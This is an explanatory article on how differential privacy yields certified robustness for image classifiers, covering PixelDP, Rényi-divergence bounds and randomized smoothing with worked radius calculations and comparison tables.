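# Differential privacy and certified robustness to adversarial attacks

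## What do differential privacy and certified robustness each promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for computations on personal data. An algorithm meets it when changing any one person's record barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs, so someone who sees the output can learn little about that person. Certified robustness is a security property of machine-learning models. A classifier is certifiably robust on an input when there is a proof that no small change to the input can change the classifier's answer. The two ideas developed separately. Differential privacy came from people who wanted to publish statistics without exposing anyone, and certified robustness came from researchers who had seen image classifiers fail on pictures that look unchanged to a person. Both limit how much a small change in the input can change the output, and in 2018 a group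 at Columbia University used this similarity to derive robustness proofs from privacy theory.

### Differential privacy on one query

Suppose a clinic has records on 100 patients, and a researcher asks how many of them have diabetes. The true count is 37. If the clinic publishes that number and the researcher already knows the status of 99 patients, the researcher can work out the status of the hundredth. To prevent this, the clinic adds random noise to the count before publishing it, and has to decide how much is enough.

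Differential privacy settles this with an inequality. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two neighbouring databases d and d′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring inputs are inputs that count as close, which for databases usually means that they differ in one record. The parameter ε caps the factor by which the probability of any outcome can differ between neighbours, and δ is a small additive allowance. Pure differential privacy is the case where δ is zero.

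In the clinic example, the neighbouring database is the one in which the hundredth patient does not have diabetes and the count is 36. Suppose the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides) of scale 1. The published count is then 38 or above with probability 18.4% if the true count is 37, and 6.8% if it is 36. The ratio of these probabilities is e, about 2.72, and no other outcome gives a larger ratio, so ε equals 1. A researcher who initially gave even odds that the hundredth patient has diabetes can become at most 73% sure either way. Raising the scale to 10 lowers ε to 0.1 and that maximum to 52.5%, but the published count is then off by ten on average.

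δ is harder to understand intuitively. *Lecture 7 composition*, a course lecture from the open-source OpenDP project, describes the definition as pure ε-privacy that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It warns that an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen row of the database in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, where n is the number of rows. For the clinic, a δ of 0.01 would therefore permit the release of one patient's whole file. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. The lecture's ideal is something like 2^−50.

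### Mechanisms and basic properties

The amount of noise a query needs depends on the most that one record can change its result. Sensitivity is the largest change in a function's output that a unit change in its input can cause. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, since one patient can change it by at most one.

The Laplace mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale (sensitivity ÷ ε) to each number it releases, and gives pure differential privacy. The Gaussian mechanism adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × sensitivity ÷ ε. Its guarantee in this standard form holds for ε up to 1 and always needs a δ above zero. For a single count, the Gaussian mechanism adds more noise, with a standard deviation of 5.3 at ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, against 1.4 for Laplace. But the two mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace uses the sum of the absolute changes across all outputs,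 while Gaussian uses the square root of the sum of their squares. If a clinic releases 100 counts and one patient could shift each of them by one, the sensitivities are 100 and 10, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 141 under Laplace and 53 under Gaussian. The choice matters a good deal for an image classifier, which handles hundreds of thousands of numbers at once.

Adding noise makes no sense when the output is not a number, such as the clinic's most common diagnosis. The clinic can instead use the exponential mechanism, which computes a score for each option from the data and picks an option with probability proportional to e^(ε × score ÷ (2 × sensitivity)). Higher-scoring options are more likely to be picked, and no single patient can change these probabilities by much.

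Post-processing is one of three properties that make the definition easy to build with. Anything computed from a private output is also private, with the same ε and δ, as long as the computation does not use the original data again. The clinic can therefore round its noisy count, plot it or feed it into a neural network.

Group privacy is the weaker guarantee that a private algorithm gives for inputs that differ by several changes. Under pure differential privacy, ε grows in proportion to the number of changes, so an algorithm with ε = 0.1 for one changed record has ε = 1 for ten. If δ is above zero, it grows too, and faster than ε. For k changes it becomes k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ, or about 25 times the original δ for those ten records.

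A privacy guarantee also weakens under composition, when several private steps use the same input. In the simplest rule, the epsilons and deltas each add up. When each step's ε is small, sharper rules let the total ε grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps in exchange for a slightly larger δ, but group privacy has no comparable improvement.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

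An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The stock illustration is a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. "Slightly" needs a measure, and the literature uses four, all of them applied to the list of differences between the original image and the altered one:

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed, however much each one changed.
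- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

Whether a change counts as small depends heavily on the measure. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values (three colours per pixel), each from 0 to 1. Here are the sizes of three changes to such an image under each measure.

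| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A patch of 300 pixels goes from black to white | 900 | 900 | 30 | 1 |
| Every value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file | 268,203 | 1,052 | 2.03 | 0.004 |

Nobody would see the last change, yet it is the largest of the three under ℓ0. A robustness claim therefore means little unless it specifies a norm and a size. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats the choice of norm as a statement of what the attacker may do and makes clear that it is not a theory of what looks similar to people. Some attacks, such as bending or rotating the picture, fit none of the four measures well.

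### Failed attacks and certificates

For some years, researchers checked defences almost entirely by attacking them, and the record was poor. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, call such defences "best effort" and list several that others broke soon after publication. One was distillation, in which a second network trains on the output probabilities of the first. Another group had argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter outside the laboratory, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the image, but an attack that survives rotation and scaling followed. The main defence still unbroken in 2018 was adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. It worked well in practice, but finding the worst possible attack on a typical network is NP-hard, meaning that no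 known method does it efficiently in general, so training uses whatever attack the search finds, which may not be the worst.

Testing a model by attacking it is unreliable because a search for bad inputs can fail even when they exist. The search may have been too weak, or it may have stalled because the defence scrambles the gradients that the attacker follows without removing the bad inputs. Zhao says that one failed attack is no evidence of robustness.

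A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size, including one found by a future attack, alters the model's answer on a given input. That size is the certified radius. It varies between inputs because a clear picture of a dog can usually be changed more than a blurred one before the model's answer changes. The true robust radius is the distance to the nearest input on which the answer changes. It is usually infeasible to compute for a large network, but the certified radius gives a lower bound. The gap between the two can be wide, so a small certified radius may mean that the model is fragile at that input or only that the proof is loose.

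A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model can classify a cat as a dog and be proven to do the same for every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore measures the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.1 or more. Its certified accuracy is 60% at radius 0.1 and 90% at radius zero, where the measure is the same as ordinary accuracy. If an attack limited to ℓ2 changes of at most 0.1 makes the model misclassify 15 of the 90, its measured accuracy under that attack is 75%. The model's true worst-case accuracy on these 100 images is then between 60% and 75%, because the certificate gives a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound, and a better proof or attack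 would narrow that range.

### The image as a database

Lecuyer and colleagues connected the two fields by applying the definition of differential privacy unchanged, treating an image as the database and its pixels as the records.

| Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Database | Image |
| Record | Pixel |
| Databases that differ in one record | Images within a set distance of each other |
| Published statistic | The classifier's scores for each label |
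| An observer who studies the output to learn about a record | An attacker who alters pixels to shift the output |

Under this reading, the inequality bounds how much the distribution of scores can shift when someone alters the image. The standard definition counts changed records, which corresponds to ℓ0 attacks, but the inequality also works if neighbours are defined as images within a given ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance of each other. The resulting defence is called PixelDP.

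An ordinary network is deterministic, so it cannot usefully satisfy the inequality. If two neighbouring images get different labels, the first image's label has probability 1 on that image and probability 0 on the other, which the inequality allows only if δ = 1. The classifier therefore has to be randomised, in practice by adding noise to the image or to an early layer of the network.

The substitution keeps the mathematics of differential privacy but not its purpose of hiding data, since the attacker generally has the image already. The parameters reflect this change. Lecuyer and colleagues ran their experiments with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair as its working setting in applying the method to a newer family of image networks. A δ of 0.05 would be close to worthless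 as a privacy promise to patients, because it would let the clinic publish each file in full with a probability of one in twenty. It is serviceable as a limit on how far a classifier's scores can drift, because the certificate can explicitly subtract δ's contribution.

### Three claims that need three proofs

Privacy in machine learning more often concerns the training data than the test input, and using the same terms for both can cause confusion. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) treats training and prediction as one function J(D, x), which takes a training set D and a test input x and returns a label. Input-level privacy is differential privacy with respect to changes in x while D stays fixed, and training-data privacy is differential privacy with respect to changes in the examples in D. *Robust Privacy* (2026)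 similarly separates guarantees that apply to the model or learning algorithm before deployment from guarantees that apply to each query as it arrives.

Three different claims then go about under the heading "privacy gives robustness".

**Input-level privacy resists changed test inputs.** This is the PixelDP claim. The privacy inequality already compares an image with its altered copy, as robustness requires. But it only bounds probabilities, and a certificate concerns the final label, so a proof still has to show when nearly equal distributions produce the same label.

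**Training-data privacy does not by itself guarantee robustness to changed test inputs.** Developers usually get training-data privacy from DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training. Its guarantee compares models trained on neighbouring datasets and does not cover altered test inputs, so a proof of robustness would need something more. Lecuyer and colleagues say that private training does not necessarily produce a model with input-level privacy, and that their own training procedure does not protect the training examples. Yan and colleagues call the two goals orthogonal and compatible, so a developer may pursue both but has to establish each one separately.

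**Training-data privacy limits the effect of poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training set.** Its inequality compares training on datasets that differ in one example, but an attacker may alter many. It also bounds the change in the distribution over trained models, while the victim cares about particular predictions. Each gap needs its own argument, and a defence against altered test inputs doesn't provide one. Zhao notes that adversarial training can harden a model around its test inputs and still leave a backdoor in the training set undetected. A backdoor attack changes both the training set D and the test input x, and neither training-data privacy nor input privacy covers both changes alone.

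## How does insensitivity to small changes become a certificate?

A private classifier's probabilities change little between neighbouring images, but its label can still flip if two classes are nearly tied. Lecuyer and colleagues first proved a bound on how much the classifier's average scores can change between neighbouring images. They then calculated how large a lead the top score needs for the label to stay the same under the worst change within that bound. Both proofs are short, but most of the practical work is building a network whose scores are private with respect to its input and estimating averages that cannot be computed exactly.

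### The average score changes little

Take one score of a randomised classifier, for instance the score for "dog" on an image x, and call it A(x). It lies between 0 and 1 and varies from run to run, because every run draws fresh noise. Write E[A(x)] for its average over the noise. If the classifier is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to its input, then for every neighbouring image x′

E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ.

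This is the expected output stability bound, which Lecuyer and colleagues describe as "rather obvious but not previously enunciated".

The privacy inequality applies to probabilities of sets of outputs, so the proof first rewrites the average using such probabilities. If A(x) always lies between 0 and 1, its average equals the area under the curve of Pr[A(x) > t] as the threshold t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the dog score is 0.2 on half of all runs and 0.8 on the other half. The probability of exceeding t is then 1 for thresholds below 0.2, one half between 0.2 and 0.8, and zero above that. The area is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, the average of the two scores.

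"The score is above t" describes a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies to it at every threshold:

Pr[A(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) > t] + δ.

Integrating both sides over t from 0 to 1 gives E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x′)] + δ, which completes the proof. The last term is δ times the length of the range, which is 1 here. For a score between 0 and b it would be bδ, so an output with no upper limit needs pure differential privacy, where δ is zero.

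The bound also requires the output to be non-negative. An algorithm that always returns −1 is perfectly private, but −1 is larger than e^ε × (−1), so the inequality fails. An early version of the paper omitted this condition. Lecuyer and colleagues later added a corrected bound that treats the positive and negative parts of the output separately, which extends the method to models that predict a number. The error did not affect their results on classifiers, whose scores are never negative.

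### How large a lead the top score needs

Let k be the label with the highest average score on x, and let i stand for any other label. The robustness condition is

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε)δ,

where the maximum runs over all the other labels. If it holds, label k also has the highest average score on every neighbouring image.

To see why, use the stability bound twice. The images x and x′ are neighbours of each other, so the bound works in both directions. With the original image on the left, it gives a floor for the top score after the attack:

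E[A_k(x′)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) ÷ e^ε.

With the altered image on the left, it gives a ceiling for every rival:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The label stays the same if the lower bound on its score is above the highest upper bound on any rival's score. Multiplying this inequality by e^ε and moving δ to the other side gives the condition. The exponent is 2ε because the top score may shrink by a factor of e^ε while a rival's score grows by the same factor.

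With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a picture that scores 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for cat passes easily, because the dog score cannot fall below 0.479 and the cat score cannot rise above 0.175. A picture that scores 0.5 for dog and 0.3 for cat fails, because the lower bound on its dog score is 0.297 and the upper bound on its cat score is 0.505. The second picture's label may still be robust, but these bounds are not enough to prove it.

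Later work has kept the lemma and reworked the privacy analysis used with it. Zhao gives the same two proofs in his 2026 monograph, and *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) combines the stability bound with a sharper analysis of Gaussian noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* derives certificates from f-DP, a form of differential privacy that replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve of error rates.

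### δ is not a chance that the certificate is false

Reading δ as the probability that privacy fails would suggest that PixelDP's δ of 0.05 makes one certificate in twenty worthless.

The certificate concerns an average, which a rare failure can move only a little. Suppose a small change to the image makes 5% of the runs go completely wrong, so that a dog score of 1 becomes 0 on those runs. The average falls by 0.05. Those runs can't lower it further, because scores lie between 0 and 1. The robustness condition already subtracts this loss from the top score's lead through the term (1 + e^ε)δ. With exact averages, meeting the condition therefore guarantees robustness for any value of δ, though a larger δ requires a larger lead.

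### One noisy run is not robust

The certificate applies to a classifier that returns the label with the highest average score. The average includes noise, but it is a fixed number for each image, so the label is fixed too.

A single run does not have this stability. If 90% of runs output "dog" on the original picture, one run in ten is wrong even without an attack. In a problem with many labels, an attack might reduce the share of "dog" outputs to 40% while no other label gets more than 20%. Most single runs would then be wrong, but the averaged classifier would still answer "dog", so the certificate would hold.

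### Building a network with private scores

PixelDP splits a network into a first stage g and a remainder h and adds noise between them, so one run computes h(g(x) + noise).

**The certificate requires a known sensitivity for g, the stage before the noise.** If the noise is added directly to the image, g leaves the image unchanged and its sensitivity is 1, measured in ℓ1 for Laplace noise and ℓ2 for Gaussian noise. The noise can also be added after the network's first layer, which is usually a linear operation such as a convolution. The sensitivity of g is then a norm of the layer's matrix. For ℓ2 attacks and Gaussian noise, it is the largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch any change to the image. For ℓ1 attacks and Laplace noise, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column.

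Attacks measured in ℓ∞ are harder to certify against. Tight bounds on the relevant norms take a lot of computation, so Lecuyer and colleagues used crude ones and obtained weak guarantees. The bound also gets looser with each layer that comes before the noise, because the designer has to multiply the layers' sensitivities. Some common components, such as batch normalisation, do not seem to allow a useful bound. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding noise early. They also removed a routine step that rescales each picture by its own brightness and contrast, because the sensitivity of that step depends on the picture.

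**The noise has to scale with the sensitivity.** PixelDP uses the standard formulas for Laplace and Gaussian noise, but multiplies the sensitivity of g by L, the attack size the designer wants to cover. For Gaussian noise with ε = 1, δ = 0.05, a sensitivity of 1 and an attack size of 0.1 in ℓ2, the standard deviation σ is about 0.25 on a pixel range from 0 to 1.

Randomised defences before PixelDP had no such rule. Some added noise without scaling it to the sensitivity of the earlier layers, and attackers broke them. Another added noise to every layer, although the privacy argument shows that one layer of properly scaled noise is enough.

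Training can undo the scaling. An optimiser can multiply the first layer's weights by 100, which makes noise of a fixed size irrelevant but raises the sensitivity by the same factor. PixelDP prevents this by holding the sensitivity of the first stage constant throughout training, either by normalising its weights or by projecting them back to an allowed set after each step. PixelDP also adds noise during training. The certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time, but Lecuyer and colleagues found that networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy. Such networks have not learned to give the right label a large lead on noisy inputs.

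**Any network can come after the noise.** Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so anything computed from g(x) + noise keeps the same ε and δ. The rest of the network, h, can therefore have any size and architecture, and the designer does not have to analyse it. Earlier certified defences had to trace the effect of a change through the whole network, which is largely why they had been limited to small models.

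The certificate holds only if no skip connection bypasses the noise. Many image networks contain skip connections, which copy the output of one layer directly to a later one. If one started before the noise and ended after it, h would receive clean data and could compute its output from that alone, so post-processing would no longer apply. Skip connections that lie entirely after the noise do not affect the certificate.

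**The noise can sit in a separate network.** An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and engineers often use one to remove noise from images. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder with a noise layer after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, a large image classifier that Google had already trained. The auto-encoder's output is private, and post-processing preserves privacy, so Inception's scores are private too. They then trained the classifier for another 20,000 steps with the auto-encoder's weights frozen. This avoided training a large network from scratch and let them certify predictions on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

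### Estimating the averages

The robustness condition uses exact average scores, which nobody can calculate for a large network. PixelDP estimates them by Monte Carlo sampling. It runs the network n times on the same image, with new noise each time, and averages the scores.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an estimate. For a classifier with K labels, all K estimates are simultaneously within

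√(ln(2K ÷ (1 − η)) ÷ (2n))

of the true averages with probability at least η. With ten labels and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.10 for 300 runs and 0.017 for 10,000 runs. PixelDP then checks the robustness condition with the pessimistic end of each interval, subtracting the margin from the top score and adding it to the others. If the condition still holds, the certificate is correct with probability at least η. This is the only source of doubt in the certificate, and more runs can make it as small as the user likes.

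Finding only the top label is easier, but it can also take many runs when the scores are close. In a conference talk on the method, Lecuyer and colleagues gave a figure of about 1,500 runs for ten labels, a gap of 0.1 between the top two scores, and 99% confidence.

The network's scores can be its output probabilities, or they can be votes, where each run gives 1 to the top-scoring label and 0 to the rest. The proof covers both. In the PixelDP experiments, votes led to higher certified accuracy, partly because they spread the averages further apart and partly because confidence intervals are tighter for vote counts. However, networks that used votes did slightly worse under actual attacks.

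### Finding the largest certifiable change

So far the attack size has been set in advance. In practice, a user wants to know the largest change a given prediction can withstand. PixelDP finds it by keeping σ fixed and increasing L until the robustness condition fails.

The general rule for group privacy would give a weak guarantee for larger changes, because δ grows quickly as inputs move further apart. PixelDP uses the noise formula instead. For a fixed σ and δ, doubling L doubles ε, as long as ε is at most 1.

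The search can also try different values of δ after the scores have been estimated. The same Gaussian noise satisfies the privacy inequality for many pairs of ε and δ, and each pair gives a valid proof, so the user can pick the proof that certifies the largest change. The search does not reduce the statistical confidence, because the intervals around the scores don't depend on L, ε or δ.

An application can use the certified radius to decide when to act on a prediction. For example, it might accept a prediction only if the radius exceeds some threshold and pass the remaining images to a person.

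### A worked radius

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ goes directly on the image, and the exact average scores are 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The sensitivity is 1, so the noise formula gives a certifiable change of

L = σε ÷ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Raising either ε or δ increases L but also makes the robustness condition harder to meet. For each ε, the largest δ the condition allows is (0.9 − 0.1e^(2ε)) ÷ (1 + e^ε), and the best choice balances ε against δ.

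| ε | Largest allowed δ | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.274σ |
| 0.70 | 0.164 | 0.347σ |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.390σ |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.386σ |

The maximum is at ε ≈ 0.94, where e^ε is 2.56 and e^(2ε) is 6.55. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore 0.655 + 3.56 × 0.0687 = 0.900. The square root is √(2 × 2.90) = 2.41, and 0.94 ÷ 2.41 = 0.390.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrote the same calculation as one formula. For a top score p and a runner-up score q, the radius is the largest value of

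σε ÷ √(2 ln(1.25(1 + e^ε) ÷ (p − e^(2ε)q)))

over all ε up to 1 for which p − e^(2ε)q is positive.

The radius is largest when δ is about 0.07. PixelDP uses a δ of 0.05, which gives a radius of 0.388σ, almost the maximum. A δ of 10^−5, which would suit personal data better, cuts the radius to 0.21σ.

Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 certify a radius of 0.235σ, and scores of 0.6 and 0.4 certify only 0.059σ. Even a perfect score of 1 certifies no more than 0.57σ, because the classical noise formula applies only up to ε = 1. Sampling error also reduces the radius. If 300 runs produce estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.10, the user has to calculate the radius from 0.8 and 0.2, which makes it about 40% smaller.

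With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.39σ is just under 0.1. This covers a change of 24 brightness steps out of 255 in one colour value, or of one step in each of about 600 values. On a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 129, more than 1,300 times the radius.

The certified radius is smaller than it needs to be. At the edge of that radius, the proof allows the dog score to fall to 0.325 and the cat score to rise to 0.325. This is impossible with only two labels, because the scores must add up to 1. Cohen and colleagues used a different proof to show that the true guarantee for these scores is about 1.28σ.

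### What a certificate promises that privacy does not, and the reverse

A privacy guarantee covers every pair of neighbouring inputs. It follows from the design of the algorithm, so a clinic can state it before collecting any data. A PixelDP network's scores have the same privacy guarantee on every image, but a robustness certificate covers only one image and depends on the network's scores for that image.

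Privacy alone can't guarantee a useful certificate. A classifier that gives every label the same score for every image is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero, but no label scores above the others, so there is no prediction to certify. To give one label a lead, the network has to be trained to recognise the object under noise.

Repetition also affects the two guarantees in opposite ways. A private algorithm reveals a little more each time it runs on the same data. Dwork's *Differential privacy* attributes the approach's success to the ability to quantify this cumulative loss. Under the simplest composition rule, 300 runs with ε = 0.94 each have a combined ε of 282, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. PixelDP, by contrast, performs hundreds of runs on one image, and its certificate improves with more runs.

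This works because the averaged classifier does not have to be private. The stability bound requires privacy only for a single run, and it applies to the exact average. The extra runs only help to estimate that average. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their estimate is not a private procedure and that they do not need composition rules. An observer with enough runs could learn the average scores precisely and perhaps distinguish the original image from an altered one. That would breach privacy, but it doesn't matter for robustness as long as both images get the same label.

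An attacker can still exploit the sampling error by submitting the same image many times. PixelDP draws new noise for each submission, and each time there is a small chance that an estimate falls outside its interval and the network certifies a prediction that is not robust. An attacker who controls the random number generator can do even better. More runs per prediction reduce the risk from repeated queries, but not the risk from an attacker who controls the generator.

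The certificate also doesn't guarantee that a user can easily find the answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two labels almost tied. The averaged classifier still has the right label, but a prediction procedure that estimates it from a limited number of runs may be unable to determine which label leads. Their procedure then abstains, so an attacker can prevent it from giving an answer much of the time.

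## Is a certificate derived from differential privacy as strong as it could be?

PixelDP's radius of 0.39σ for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is less than a third of 1.28σ, the largest radius provable from those two scores alone. A designer who relies on PixelDP's 2018 proof therefore needs 3.3 times as much noise to certify a given radius at these scores, and noisier images are harder to classify. A 2019 proof reached 1.28σ without privacy theory, and a 2024 proof showed that a sharper form of differential privacy also gives this radius.

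### Two losses in the first proof

PixelDP takes its pair (ε, δ) from the textbook formula for Gaussian noise, which trades accuracy for simple algebra. The exact value is also known. Let the attacker's change have ℓ2 length r, and write μ for r ÷ σ. The smallest δ that goes with a given ε is then

δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

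At the edge of the 2018 certificate, where ε is 0.94 and r is 0.39σ, the textbook formula gives a δ of 0.069. The exact value is 0.0016, about forty times smaller. Using the exact formula for δ in PixelDP's robustness condition, with ε still at 0.94, doubles the radius to 0.79σ. The best choice is ε = 0 and δ = 0.4, which gives 1.05σ. These parameters would be unacceptable for protecting patients' privacy, but they are usable for certifying a classifier. With them, the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most 40 percentage points, so a dog score of 0.9 stays above 0.5 and a cat score of 0.1 stays below it.

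The other loss comes from how PixelDP applies the privacy inequality. It applies the inequality to the outcome "dog", which gives a floor of (0.9 − δ) ÷ e^ε on the dog score after the attack. The inequality holds for every set of outcomes, so it also holds for "not dog". That gives a ceiling of 0.1 × e^ε + δ on the total score of all other labels, and the dog score is at least 1 minus this ceiling. When a label already has most of the probability, this second floor is much higher, because multiplying 0.1 by e^ε lowers the floor less than dividing 0.9 by it. With the textbook δ and the largest attack that the 2018 certificate covers, the floor on the dog score rises from 0.325 to 0.675.

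The largest certifiable change for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 depends on both choices as follows.

| | Inequality applied to "dog" (PixelDP) | Inequality applied to "not dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook δ | 0.39σ | 0.54σ |
| Exact δ | 1.05σ | 1.28σ |

The textbook formula causes most of the shortfall. Correcting both losses gives the full 1.28σ while still using (ε, δ)-privacy, although the best (ε, δ) pair depends on the scores. The researchers who improved on PixelDP in 2018 and 2019 used other methods.

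### A better radius from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept PixelDP's noise but measured its effect with Rényi divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) ÷ (α − 1),

where E_Q averages over outcomes drawn from Q. A higher order puts more weight on outcomes that are far more likely under P than under Q.

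Their proof compares two quantities. One is the divergence that an attack can create. For two Gaussians whose centres lie r apart it is exactly αr² ÷ (2σ²), and passing the noisy image through a network cannot increase it. The other is the divergence that an attack needs in order to change the label. Let p₁ be the probability that the network outputs the top label on a noisy copy of the image, and p₂ the same for the runner-up. The cheapest way to change the label is to bring these two to a tie and rescale all the other labels by a common factor, which takes a divergence of

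−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M),

where M = (½p₁^(1−α) + ½p₂^(1−α))^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂ that leans towards the smaller one. As long as the attack creates less divergence than this, the label cannot change. The certified radius is therefore

σ · √(−(2/α) · ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M)),

for whichever α makes it largest.

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the best order is close to 1.5. M is then 0.225, the logarithm of 0.45 is −0.799, and the radius is σ√(1.333 × 0.799), or 1.03σ. This is more than two and a half times PixelDP's radius, but slightly less than the 1.05σ that PixelDP's condition gives with the exact δ. In this example, then, the gain over PixelDP comes from replacing the textbook formula.

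The bound is still somewhat loose because a label carries much less information than the noisy image. The bound could be exact only if the network's output preserved all of the divergence between the two Gaussians. A choice between "dog" and "cat" can't do that, because the likelihood ratio of the two Gaussians varies continuously from point to point.

Li and colleagues also treated ℓ1 attacks, using Laplace noise of scale λ, and obtained a radius of −λ · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂). For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this is 1.61λ, while PixelDP's condition gives 1.10λ. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work had shown the new bound to be tight when there are two labels. Laplace noise satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = r ÷ λ and δ = 0, so the gap between the two radii does not come from a textbook approximation. It disappears when the ordinary privacy inequality is applied to "not dog" instead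 of "dog". The label is then guaranteed to stay the same as long as e^ε × (1 − p₁ + p₂) is below 1, which gives exactly the radius of Li and colleagues.

### The worst classifier is a half-space

Cohen and colleagues dropped divergences as well. They renamed the method randomized smoothing, since their analysis no longer involved privacy. The method adds noise directly to the image and returns the label that the underlying network, called the base classifier, predicts most often.

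Suppose the base classifier outputs "dog" on 90% of noisy copies of an image x and "cat" on the rest, and nothing else about it is known. An attacker then moves x by a distance r. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that fits the 90% figure and outputs "dog" least often on noisy copies of the moved image. If even that classifier outputs "dog" more than half the time, so does every other classifier that fits the figure.

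The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to test one statistical hypothesis against another, identifies this classifier. Its "cat" region may contain only 10% of the noise around x, and it should contain as much as possible of the noise around the moved image. The best region consists of the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is highest. For two Gaussians of equal width, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of the attack and is constant at right angles to it. The "cat" region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack.

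The remaining calculation is one-dimensional, however many pixels the image has. For 10% of the noise around x to lie beyond the boundary, the boundary must be 1.28σ from x, because Φ(1.28) is 0.9. Moving the image a distance r toward the boundary leaves it 1.28σ − r away, so the probability of "dog" falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). This probability reaches one half when r is 1.28σ.

With more labels, the worst classifier has two parallel boundaries. The top label occupies the side away from the attack, the runner-up occupies the far side in the attack's direction, and the other labels lie in between. After the attack,

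- the top label's probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ), and
- the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The first stays above the second as long as r is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is (σ/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) = 1.28σ. At PixelDP's limit of 0.39σ, the dog probability can fall no lower than 0.81, but the 2018 proof could guarantee only 0.325.

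Here are the certified radii from the three proofs for several pairs of probabilities, in multiples of σ.

| p₁ and p₂ | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |

The textbook formula's limit on ε caps PixelDP's radius, while the other two radii grow without limit as p₁ approaches 1. An unlimited radius makes sense when p₁ equals 1, because Gaussian noise can move an input anywhere, so a classifier that outputs "dog" on every noisy copy must output "dog" almost everywhere.

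Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius cannot be improved. For any change longer than R, some base classifier has exactly the observed probabilities but a smoothed label that differs after the change. The half-space construction gives such a classifier for every direction, so the largest set of changes that the two probabilities can certify is the ball of radius R.

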